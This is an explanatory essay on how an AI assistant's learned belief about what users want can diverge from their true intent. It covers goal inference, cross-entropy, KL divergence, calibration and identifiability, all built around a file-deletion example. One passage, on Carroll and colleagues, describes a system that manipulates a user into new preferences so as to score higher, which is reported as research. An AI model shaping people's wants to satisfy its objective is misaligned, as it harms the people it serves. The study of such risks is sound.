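# How a Model's Belief About What Users Want Can Differ From What They Want

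## What a model believes a person wants, and what the person wants

An AI assistant, today usually built on a large language model, carries out requests written in ordinary language. It has to fill in what a request leaves out, using an estimate, often implicit, of what people who write such requests tend to want. Researchers study this estimate under headings such as goal inference, intent recognition and preference learning. Errors in the estimate can go unnoticed for a long time, because the most common interpretation is correct for most requests.

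Suppose a user tells a file-management assistant to "delete the old reports". The request fits two intents, where an intent is what a person wants done when making a request.

| Intent | True probability | Probability the model gives |
|---|---|---|
| A: delete them all | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| B: delete the drafts, keep the finals | 0.03 | 0.001 |

The numbers are invented. The model correctly identifies the most likely intent, and its probability for each intent is off by less than three percentage points. But it puts the probability of intent B at one thirtieth of the true value.

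### From intent to action

The person has an intent, g, and writes a request, x. The system forms a belief about g from x and picks an action based on that belief. The system receives only x from the person, if x includes the context (the contents of the folder, the conversation so far, and whatever the system knows about the user).

The true intent distribution, p(g | x), is how often people who make request x in a given context have intent g. The learned goal distribution, q(g | x), is the probability that a model assigns, explicitly or implicitly, to each of the same intents. The gap is the difference between p and q for a given request and context. An inferred goal is what the model takes the person to want, usually the intent with the largest q.

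Two more basic quantities fix p. One is the prior, p(g), which is how common each intent is before anyone has written anything. The other is p(x | g), how often a person with intent g writes exactly x. Bayes' rule combines them:

p(g | x) = p(x | g) p(g) / Σ p(x | g′) p(g′)

with the sum running over all the intents g′ that x could express. In the example, suppose that 80% of people who come to tidy such a folder want everything gone and 20% want to keep the finals. Of the first group 48.5% write the bare words "delete the old reports", and the rest phrase it some other way. People who want to keep the finals mostly mention them, and only 6% write the bare words. Then 0.8 × 0.485 = 0.388 of all users send this request with intent A and 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012 send it with intent B. Dividing each by their total, 0.400, gives 0.97 and 0.03.

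A system that reasons this way needs a behaviour model, which is its own version of p(x | g), an assumption about what people say or do given what they want. If the model in the example had the right prior but assumed that people who want to keep the finals write the bare words only 0.2% of the time, it would arrive at 0.999. It would also arrive at 0.999 if its behaviour model were right but its prior for intent B were 0.8% instead of 20%.

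Some systems carry out the calculation explicitly. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for grid puzzles and simulated households. It starts with a uniform prior over goals and assumes that the human plans roughly rationally towards one of them and sometimes says part of the plan aloud. A language model scores how likely each sentence would be under each plan. The assistant then takes the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals that are still possible. If the human asks for "the red key" and several keys are red, it fetches the one that fits the human's probable route. A behaviour model can easily go wrong. For example, an assistant that counts its own past actions as evidence can infer from not having moved so far that the human must have a goal that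 needs no help, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had to exclude those actions from the evidence.

People also word their requests to suit what they think the assistant is like. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The user wants good tea, but has not thought of the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, which are the nearest. The user also tells the robot to fetch the ladder, climb it and take the good leaves, not knowing that the robot cannot climb ladders. The robot cannot follow this plan literally, but the plan is good evidence about the goal once the robot works out what the user believed it would achieve. Mechergui and Sreedharan call a stated goal misaligned if some sequence of actions would satisfy it and still miss the true goal. By that definition, "delete the old reports" is misaligned for everyone with intent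 B.

### Measuring the gap

Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to what came next. The loss is zero for an event the model gave probability 1, and large for one it thought nearly impossible. Developers minimise this loss in pretraining, when a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text. Nobody has labelled the text with intents, so a low loss doesn't necessarily mean a small gap between what the model believes a person wants and what the person wants.

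Suppose, though, that someone could score the example model on intents directly. Its average loss, or cross-entropy, would be 0.208 using natural logarithms, nearly all of it from the 3% of users with intent B. A model that gave exactly 0.97 and 0.03 would still have an average loss of 0.135, because the request does not reveal which kind of user wrote it. The difference, 0.073, is the extra loss from using q when the truth is p, and is called the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). No model can reduce the 0.135, so minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising KL divergence, as *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) notes.

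Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all intents, which is 0.029 in the example. Unlike KL divergence, it does not depend on the ratios between the probabilities. If the true split were even and a model gave 0.529 and 0.471, the total variation distance would be the same, but the KL divergence would be more than forty times smaller than the example's. Which measure gives the better warning depends on how serious a mistake about the rare intent would be, and the example does not yet include payoffs to measure that.

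A model is calibrated if the things it gives probability x happen a fraction x of the time. The example model is not calibrated, because it is right about only 97% of the users it is 99.9% sure about. But a calibrated model can still have a gap. Suppose half of the people who send this request work under audit rules, and 5% of those people want to keep the finals, compared with 1% of the others. A model that ignores the difference and gives everyone a 3% probability of wanting to keep them is perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong about p in both contexts.

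### Three things "the true distribution" can mean

So far, p has been a frequency, the share of people sending this request in this context who want each thing. On this reading, a match means that q equals p, and a researcher could check it by asking a thousand such users what they want. The answer depends on how narrowly the researcher defines the context, as the audit case shows.

Frequencies describe a group of users, but this user either wants the finals kept or does not, and usually knows which. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set up their problem this way, with a human who knows the one true goal and an assistant that has to infer it. The true distribution then puts all its weight on a single intent, and q matches it exactly only if q gives that intent probability 1. Four ambiguous words are not enough evidence to justify that. A system can still get the frequencies right among people it cannot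 tell apart from this one, and narrow that group as it learns more. It can also be scored on the individual. If this user has intent B, the example model's log loss is 6.9, compared with 3.5 for a model that had the frequencies right.

Experiments tend to adopt the single-intent reading because it makes scoring possible. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts with a complete specification of a task, and a model writes a short request that omits some of the details. The assistant then writes a full specification based on its implicit estimate of what the user wants, and is scored on the share of the original details that this specification contains, weighted by importance. The score measures how well the assistant recovers one known intent, but not how many other people might send the same request with different details in mind.

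In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic distinguishes three layers of what a person wants: immediate desires, the final goals behind them, and background desiderata, which are standards the person might not mention even when spelling out those goals. Mechergui and Sreedharan's example is that nobody would remember to specify that tea needs water. Keeping the finals could easily be a standard of this kind. Under the constitution, Claude should look for the "most plausible interpretation" of what people want and seek clarification where there is genuine ambiguity. A model that gives intent A a probability of 0.97 and one that gives it 0.999 agree on the most plausible interpretation, but they could disagree on whether the ambiguity is genuine.

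Third, the user may not have a settled want yet. Perhaps they have not thought about the finals, and would say "oh, keep those" on seeing the list. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) models users this way. A simulated user starts with a few abstract requirements, such as "includes an animal", and more specific ones ("a pet", then "a cat") form only when the assistant asks about them directly or shows something that fits. Until then the user cannot ask for them. One of the two models tested, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly asked clarifying questions when prompted to help users discover their intents. The simulated users could not answer, and on a drawing task the share of intents discovered fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. This result depends partly on how Kim and colleagues built the simulated users, but people briefing a designer can also be unsure what they want until they see an example.

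For such a user, p doesn't determine a choice between A and B when they make the request. A model's belief can match the coarse want (less clutter) or what the person would settle on after seeing the options. Kim and colleagues assume that this later preference exists before the exchange, so the assistant can only bring out what the user is already disposed towards. They acknowledge that people sometimes form a want during the exchange, which gives the assistant more influence over the outcome, and that people also abandon wants, which their model leaves out.

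Wants can also change after they have formed. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes an intent as a task with a set of details, such as finding a restaurant with a given city and cuisine. Between turns, the user may reveal a new detail, revise an earlier one, or switch to another task. When the user only reveals a detail, the intent stays the same and q should become more concentrated on it. A revision or a switch changes the intent, so a belief that was right becomes wrong even if the original inference was sound.

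The hardest case is the one in which the assistant itself changes what the person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob now never wants to see it, but after the change he would always want to. In their toy numbers, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one +100, so a system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him whenever the interaction runs to more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. A match between q and p then means little until someone has decided whether Bob's current or later preferences count. A system could even produce a match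 by changing Bob until its belief about him became true.

The rest of the argument mostly uses the frequency reading, since that is the one that training on many people's text could plausibly approximate.

### Why predicting text involves guessing at goals

A base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict text, never sees an intent. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that it has reason to infer intents anyway. In his picture, authors with beliefs and desires come from a population, each forms an intention to communicate something, and the intention produces the text. The model sees only the last step. But the text so far is evidence about its author, and the author's intention affects what comes next. For the ideal predictor,

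p(next words | x) = Σ p(next words | x, g) p(g | x)

where the sum again runs over intents. Someone who has written "delete the old reports" and wants them all gone might go on "the folder should be empty by Friday". Someone with intent B might go on "but leave the signed ones". To give the two continuations their right probabilities, a predictor has to weight them as if by p(g | x).

Andreas claims that actual models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these representations then influence what the models write. He illustrates both claims with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believes one set of propositions, another believes a second set, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles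 that were not labeled by author. After five propositions, a linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for one type, 89% of what the network generated fitted that type.

His evidence from real text is older and less complete. A 2017 model trained on 82 million Amazon reviews had a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was praising or complaining, and it predicted star ratings, grouped into two classes, with 92% accuracy. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, a prompt describing a careful expert raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%.

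Andreas acknowledges that the experiments cover only narrow slices of goals and beliefs, all in English, and do not show a general representation of what an author wants. A trained network also only approximates the ideal predictor in the equation, and even a very good approximation need not contain anything that corresponds to g. More importantly for assistants, he points out that a language model represents a population of authors, while many applications need a model of a specific one. The weights p(g | x) that help predict internet text reflect the people who wrote it, who may not resemble the people now asking an assistant to delete files.

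### Where the belief sits in a language model

A planner like that of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stores its q as a list of numbers. A language model has no such list, but researchers can look for its q in at least three places: its internal representations, the probabilities of the words it produces, and the probabilities it states when asked.

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote messages in which someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The final sentences were identical, and only an earlier clause set the intent. In six open models, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations) could tell the two intents apart with essentially perfect accuracy, while a classifier that counted words did no better than chance on phrasings it had not seen. The probe also reached 99% in the base versions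 of two of the models. This supports Andreas's first claim. The evidence for the second is weaker. When the person wanted recognition, three of the six models gave it without unrequested feedback only 57 to 65% of the time. That figure rose to between 85 and 98% when Kwon shifted the internal state along a direction related to the intent.

This single-author preprint tested models of modest size, and the larger ones mostly did what the sender wanted without help. Its probe separates two clearly signalled intents, which shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model has a full q that would weigh an ambiguous request at 97 to 3.

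A model's probabilities can be read from its output words or obtained by asking for them, and the two can differ widely. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. Across five such tasks, the model's answers were at a total variation distance of 0.52 from the target, compared with 0.03 when it was asked to describe the distribution in a single reply. Base models sampled better than their assistant versions, though not well. On American opinion surveys, asking directly for the distribution came closer to the real answers (0.22) than pooling the replies of a hundred simulated respondents (0.46).

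In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), Liu, Kaneko and Chu had three open models predict how people in particular countries answer the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the answer with the highest output probability. The stated percentages had roughly the spread of real human opinion, while the output probabilities were concentrated on one or two options. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had already named this discrepancy the knowledge-to-simulation gap.

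The figures a model states may not be its real belief. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) found that measuring probabilities directly was a better test of what models know about language than prompting. A review by Steyvers and Peters, which *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarises, also finds stated confidence less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models came closer to human data when they stated a distribution, but models specialised in human behaviour tended to do better when the experimenters sampled from them. Centaur-70B, one of the specialised models, ranked second-best on sampled answers and last on stated ones.

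Part of the conflict arises because the numbers serve different purposes. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a biased coin. A model that continues ordinary text should say "heads" as often as people write it. A model asked to predict the next toss should say "heads" every time if heads is even slightly more likely, because that maximises its chance of being right. A model asked for the probability should give the coin's actual bias. Each answer is correct for its task. Wagner and Abend advise anyone who wants the probability of an event to have the model report it. Differences in purpose don't explain the whole conflict, since Jang and colleagues explicitly told their model to vary its answers and it did not. Further training helps with this failure. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that one to three GPU-hours of it bring a model's sampling much closer to the distributions it states,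 while prompting and decoding settings achieve little.

The same ambiguity affects the file assistant. If it deletes everything 999 times in 1,000, it could have a belief of 0.999 in intent A, or a belief of 0.97 or even 0.6 and a habit of acting on the most likely intent. In the running example, 0.999 is defined as the belief the system uses to choose what to do. For a real system, someone would have to establish that figure, and asking the model for it might well produce a different one.

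## What cross-entropy training guarantees

Suppose people always state their intent in the text that follows a request. Someone who writes "delete the old reports" goes on to write "all of them" or "only the drafts", and the training data contains both the request and what follows. A model that predicts the next words then also has to predict the intent, so the training loss scores its q directly. People often leave their intent unstated, but that is a separate problem.

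### The best possible predictor

For one request, adding and subtracting the same term splits the cross-entropy in two:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(g) log q(g) = −Σ p(g) log p(g) + Σ p(g) log [p(g) / q(g)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first part, H(p), is the entropy of the true distribution, and the model has no influence on it. The second part is the KL divergence, which is never negative. This follows from the fact that log z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = q/p gives

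−KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0

So the lowest possible loss is H(p), and only q = p reaches it. In the example, H(p) is 0.135 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) and the KL divergence is 0.073. Statisticians call a loss proper if the true probabilities minimise it on average. Maximising accuracy does not require the true probabilities, because a model that always picks intent A is right 97% of the time whether it gives A a probability of 0.97 or 0.999.

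The same identity holds for whole documents, as *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) states. The log probability of a document is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so a model that matches the true next-token distribution at every position also matches the true distribution over documents. In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) state that the unique minimiser of the next-word loss is the true distribution of the next word, for every context that occurs in the training distribution. They add that no real model can be expected to reach this minimum, because data, model size and optimisation all have limits.

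### Why real training stops short

**Finite data.** The derivation averages over everyone who sends the request, but training uses a sample. If the request occurs 30 times in the training text, there is a 40% chance that none of the writers has intent B. A model that fitted such a sample perfectly would give B a probability of zero. Even with 1,000 occurrences, the observed share of B would typically be off by half a percentage point.

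Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse the extreme case of facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts. A model that matched the training distribution exactly would avoid these errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data. Users' intents are less arbitrary than birthdays. Someone who asks to "clear out the old invoices" probably resembles someone who asks to delete old reports, so a model can learn about one request from the other, provided the two groups of users want similar things.

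More data helps only slowly with rare cases. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, use a classic result about data whose frequencies follow a power law with exponent α. After m observations, the share of observations that are items seen exactly once falls roughly as m^(1/α − 1). They measured α as close to 1 for two collections of English text and 1.5 for code. With α at 1.1, ten times as much data reduces that share by only about a fifth. They measured word frequencies, and it is a conjecture that rare intents follow a similar law.

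A typical language model can't represent every possible set of word probabilities. It summarises the context in a list of d numbers and scores each word in its vocabulary by comparing that list with a similar list for the word. The vocabulary usually has many more than d words. Saunshi and colleagues show that, with the words' lists held fixed, the best such model gets certain weighted averages of the word probabilities right but may get individual probabilities wrong. In the extreme case, two words with identical lists always receive equal probabilities, even if their true probabilities differ.

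A model with limited capacity can also fail to learn a rare pattern at all. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) compares a model of fixed size to someone packing a knapsack. In this theory, learning a fact uses up capacity and reduces the average loss in proportion to how often the fact comes up, so facts in a small, knowledge-dense part of the training mix become worth learning only once their frequency or the model's size passes a threshold. If patterns in what people want compete for capacity in the same way, a model could fail to learn intent B even after minimising its loss as far as its size allows.

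**Imperfect optimisation.** Training changes the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. For intent B, the slope of the loss with respect to its score is q − p, or −0.029. The pressure to correct the error is therefore proportional to the three-percentage-point difference, even though the model's probability for B is too low by a factor of thirty, and it arises only when the request appears in the training data. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) found that under plain gradient descent, the loss falls more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones. The Adam optimiser is less sensitive to this problem.

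Developers minimise the average loss over the contexts in the training data. If a model's average loss is within ε nats per token of the best possible, and one context makes up a share w of predictions, the KL divergence in that context can be as large as ε/w. For a context that never occurs in training, w is zero and the average loss sets no limit on the error.

### What the error costs in training

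If the request appears once in every 10,000 documents and each document has 1,000 tokens, the model has to predict the intent once in every ten million tokens. The example model loses 0.073 nats each time, which adds about 7 billionths of a nat to the average loss per token. The average would fall by more than a hundred times that amount if the model reduced its loss by a ten-thousandth of a nat on one token in every hundred.

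A low overall loss therefore puts almost no limit on the model's divergence on this request. Even if we knew that a model was within a thousandth of a nat per token of the optimum, the bound ε/w would allow a KL divergence of 10,000 nats here. Nobody can tell from the loss alone whether a model is that close, because the entropy of human text is unknown.

Even if the model assigned intent B a probability of one in a billion, the extra loss would average only 49 billionths of a nat per token over the training data. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the extra loss per occurrence would rise from 0.073 to 0.49 nats.

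Log loss weights errors by frequency, not by harm. Suppose that in a context as common as the deletion request, 97% of writers use one spelling of a word and 3% use another. A model that gives the rarer spelling a probability of 0.001 incurs the same penalty of 0.073 nats. The deletion error could make someone lose their final reports, but the loss contains no term that distinguishes it from the spelling error.

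Saunshi and colleagues prove that if a model's average loss is within ε of the optimum, a linear classifier using the model's features can solve certain text-classification tasks with an error of order √ε. These tasks must also be solvable by a linear classifier that uses the true next-word probabilities. Identifying a user's intent plausibly meets this condition if people always go on to state their intent.

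*The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that cross-entropy can be a poor predictor of later performance, and that coverage, the probability a model places on good responses, is a better one. Next-word prediction improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy. Methods that sample many responses and keep the best depend on coverage. If the example model repeatedly sampled interpretations of the request, it would need about 1,000 samples on average to produce intent B, compared with 33 for a model that had the frequencies right. This might be enough for a system that can generate thousands of candidates and recognise the right one, but an assistant that interprets the request once and then acts will almost never choose intent B.

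### When low loss produces calibration

Calibration is a weaker condition than a match, so training might achieve it without reaching the minimum loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for predictions with two outcomes, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of its outputs would lower its expected loss. An adjustment here is a rule that replaces the model's probability with another based only on that probability, such as replacing every 0.001 with 0.03.

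If an event happens in a fraction v of the cases where the model gives it probability v, then v is the best single number to give in those cases, because the loss is proper. If it happens in some other fraction, replacing v with that fraction lowers the loss. The example model fails this test when judged on the deletion request alone, because giving 0.03 instead of 0.001 would lower its average loss by 0.073 nats.

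A model can be wrong about one request and still be calibrated across a larger set. Suppose it gives some unlikely intent a probability of 0.001 on each of 100 equally common requests. The true probability is 0.03 for the deletion request and about 0.0007 for each of the other 99. The average is about 0.001, so the model is calibrated across the set. A correction based only on the predicted probability would change all 100 predictions in the same way, so improving the one for the deletion request would make the others worse.

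Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. They allow only gentle adjustments, in which similar predictions receive similar changes. For cross-entropy, the adjustment can change the prediction's log-odds by at most 4. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, the largest correlation between the model's errors and any gently varying function of its prediction. If s is their version of this error for cross-entropy, the best gentle adjustment would reduce the loss by between 2s² and 4s. For the deletion request on its own, s is 0.029 and the reduction is 0.073, which is between the limits of 0.0017 and 0.116. The same inequality implies that if no gentle adjustment could reduce the loss by more than 0.0002 nats, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

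Minimising a proper loss over a restricted class of models doesn't always produce a calibrated model. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of an outcome. In their example, half the cases have outcome 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have outcome 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of outcome 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, one half from −1 to 1, and 1 above that. A smooth S-curve can't follow these steps, and the curve with the lowest loss is badly miscalibrated. Logistic regression can also predict one half for every case, which would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

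A deep network is more flexible, since an extra layer or two could carry out a gentle adjustment. If such an adjustment would noticeably reduce the loss, the training process or the engineers would probably have found it already. Błasiok and colleagues call this explanation informal, and it applies to the loss on new data rather than on the training set. They suggest that earlier image classifiers were poorly calibrated because developers trained them to fit small datasets perfectly. Language models learn from so much text that their loss on new data is nearly the same as their training loss.

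### Calibration over meanings

These results concern a single prediction with two possible outcomes, but a person can express the same intent in many ways. "All of them", "everything" and "the whole lot" mean the same thing here, and a model that predicts each next token well might still assign the wrong total probability to that meaning.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) defines calibration over classes of answers with the same meaning. A function sorts every possible answer into a class, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's confidence is the total probability of the answers in its most likely class. Among the questions on which a calibrated model's confidence is 70%, its most likely class is correct 70% of the time.

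Nakkiran and colleagues propose a way that ordinary pretraining could make a model calibrated over meanings. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions on which it is 70% confident. It could lower its loss by reducing, on those questions, the probability of every string that expresses the meaning it considers most likely. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this type would help. They then assume, with only partial theoretical support, that a pretrained model has already made any such improvement that is easy to learn.

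Whether this improvement is easy to learn depends on what the model can work out before it answers. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make all Paris-type answers less likely, it has to estimate before the first token how likely it is to give one. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that if the model has this estimate at every point in the answer, a small circuit added to it could make the adjustment, although this does not guarantee that training finds the circuit. The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated on questions where they can estimate the distribution of their own answers, even if they can't identify the correct one.

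The paper tests this with over 650 evaluations on models of roughly 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets contain math problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two contain factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). For each question, the model was given five worked examples and sampled 50 times. The answers were then grouped by meaning, and the share in the largest group was used as the model's confidence.

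Base models that answered in a word, a phrase or a single sentence were almost always well calibrated. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, even though they got fewer questions right. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions, were not reliably calibrated and were usually overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the version tuned only on example responses stayed fairly well calibrated, while the version that also had preference training with a method called DPO was much less well calibrated. The theory does not predict that DPO will produce calibrated models, because DPO does not minimise a proper loss.

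Chain-of-thought answers, in which a model writes out its reasoning first, were not reliably calibrated either. On mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was nearly always right, but many of the 50 samples gave a different answer. This fits the mechanism, since a model that has to work out an answer cannot predict it beforehand. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 models to predict each model's distribution of final answers directly from the question. Where the add-on succeeded, the original model tended to be well calibrated.

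Other researchers have found the same effect of instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and raised expected calibration error, the typical difference between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%. Putting the question in the chat format that tuned models normally use added another 2.7%. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that tuned models were less well calibrated than their base versions in every language tested.

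The evidence for base models is encouraging, but Nakkiran and colleagues tested questions with known answers, not user intents. The theory could in principle extend to intents. If people always stated what they want, B could sort the text after a request into "delete everything" and "keep the finals". For the theory to apply, the model would also have to predict which intent it was about to write down, and the requests would have to resemble its training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail on unusual material, such as questions chosen because people commonly get them wrong.

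Their results also cover only the most likely class. Suppose there is a third intent, C, and the true probabilities are 0.97 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.01 for C. A model that assigns them 0.97, 0.001 and 0.029 is perfectly calibrated about its top choice, but it underestimates B by a factor of twenty. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that their mechanism does not extend to calibration over all classes at once, because that would require too many adjustments to learn efficiently.

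### Calibrated and still wrong

Full calibration does not guarantee a match, as the audit example showed, and the errors can be much larger than in that example. Suppose that 6% of requests to delete old reports concern folders where intent B has a probability of 0.5, and that nobody has intent B in the other 94%. Overall, 3% of users have intent B, as before, so a model that always says 0.03 is still perfectly calibrated. But it underestimates the probability of B by a factor of almost seventeen in the 6%, and it gives B a probability of 0.03 in the rest, where the true probability is zero.

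Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separate the two kinds of error. If S is the model's prediction, C the true frequency among cases that get the same prediction, X the full context and Y the outcome, then

average log loss = average KL(C‖S) + I(Y; X | S) + H(Y | X)

The first term is miscalibration. The second, called the grouping loss, is the information about the outcome that is present in the context but missing from the prediction. The third is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the whole context. *Beyond calibration* (2022) had already used a decomposition of this kind to study neural networks. For the folders, it gives these figures in nats per request:

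| What the model says about B | Miscalibration | Grouping loss | Remaining uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 everywhere | 0.073 | 0.093 | 0.042 | 0.208 |
| 0.03 everywhere | 0 | 0.093 | 0.042 | 0.135 |
| 0.5 or 0, depending on the folder | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.042 |

The floor of 0.135 therefore applied only to models that had no information about the kind of folder. Correcting the example model's calibration removes 0.073 nats but leaves a larger error. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that any method that only rescales a model's existing predictions can reduce the miscalibration but not the grouping loss. To reduce the grouping loss, the model has to use information about the folder.

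Cross-entropy rewards a model for learning the difference between the folders, and perfect training would remove the grouping loss. In practice, the outcome probably depends on how easy the difference is to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues extend their argument to several groups at once and conclude that a model should be calibrated within each group if it can easily tell which one a case belongs to. If the 6% are all in a directory named "audit", a language model could well learn the difference. If they differ only in a detail of the company's retention rules, the model could remain calibrated overall but be wrong in both groups. In either case, it would get a perfect score on a calibration test that pooled all the folders.

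### Long outputs

During training, a model predicts the next token in text that people wrote. When it writes something long, such as a plan for tidying a folder, it has to continue from its own earlier words, and small errors can lead it into contexts that are rare in the training data. The guarantee about average loss barely constrains the model's predictions in those contexts.

Cao and colleagues measured one consequence by testing whether models are entropy calibrated, meaning that a model's average uncertainty while generating text equals its average log loss on human text. They tested base models from four families, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and programming solutions of up to 1,024 tokens. As the text went on, the loss per token on human text stayed flat or fell slightly, while the uncertainty per token on the models' own text kept rising.

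This drift can occur even when the average error per token is small. Cao and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model's KL divergence from the truth averages ε per token, its uncertainty at step t can be off by as much as ε + √(εt). If ε is 0.001, the error can reach about one nat at the thousandth token. This is a worst case, but the measured drift hardly improved with scale on ordinary prose, though it improved faster on code. At the rate Cao and colleagues estimate for prose, reducing the calibration error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

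Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely words, reduces the uncertainty, and so does instruction tuning. Both raised the log loss on human text because they take probability away from less common continuations. Some of the largest tuned models ended up with too little uncertainty. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could in theory be calibrated without raising the log loss, by adjusting each candidate word according to how uncertain the text after it would be. Their procedure needs a separate predictor for every word in the vocabulary at every step, so they describe it as impractical.

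## Why fitting the text does not settle the goals behind it

Few people who write "delete the old reports" also say exactly what they want kept. If they leave their intent g unstated, the training data contains their requests and follow-ups but not g, so the loss no longer scores a model's belief about g.

Let x now stand for everything a person writes, the request and any follow-up. Since p(g, x) = p(x) p(g | x), and the same holds for q, the log ratio of the two joint distributions splits into a sum:

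log [p(g, x) / q(g, x)] = log [p(x) / q(x)] + log [p(g | x) / q(g | x)]

Averaging over people and the texts they write gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(p(g, x)‖q(g, x)) = KL(p(x)‖q(x)) + E[KL(p(g | x)‖q(g | x))]

The left side measures how wrong the model is about intents and texts together. Pretraining lowers the text term, KL(p(x)‖q(x)). The goal term is the average divergence between the true distribution of intents given the text and the one the model learned. The training data doesn't directly constrain the goal term, which can take any value, including infinity, even when the text term is zero.

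When people always state their intents and the model understands them, the goal term is zero and the text loss covers everything. Otherwise, a developer building an assistant on a text predictor may need a further step to obtain q(g | x), and the text loss does not score that step either.

### Equal loss, opposite beliefs

Suppose half of the people who write to a file assistant want files deleted and half want them sorted into folders. Half of all messages contain the phrase "clean this up". Two models give each goal a prior of 0.5, but their behaviour models link the phrase to opposite goals.

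| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the phrase under goal 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of the phrase under goal 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Predicted frequency of the phrase | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average loss, in nats | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Probability of goal 1 after the phrase | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Both models predict the phrase perfectly, so no amount of this data would favour one over the other. If M is right, N has a text term of zero and a goal term of 1.76 nats, and an assistant that acted on N's most likely goal would do the wrong thing for nine out of ten people who use the phrase. For any a from 0 to 1, a model that gives the phrase probability a under goal 1 and 1 − a under goal 2 also predicts it half the time, and on seeing it gives goal 1 probability a. The data therefore fits any belief about how likely goal 1 is when a user writes the phrase.

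Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) describes the swap between M and N as a standard feature of models with hidden classes, where exchanging the class labels never changes the distribution of the observed data. Statisticians usually regard this as harmless, because someone who uses such a model to sort bacteria into groups can look at the groups afterwards and name them. An assistant can't leave the naming until afterwards, because the label determines whether it deletes the files.

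Real text contains clues that would tell M and N apart. People who want files deleted may later mention disk space, and people who want them sorted may mention folder names. If other text links those words to the right goals, N will predict the follow-ups badly and its loss will rise. A complete reversal can therefore persist only where the surrounding text contains no such clues.

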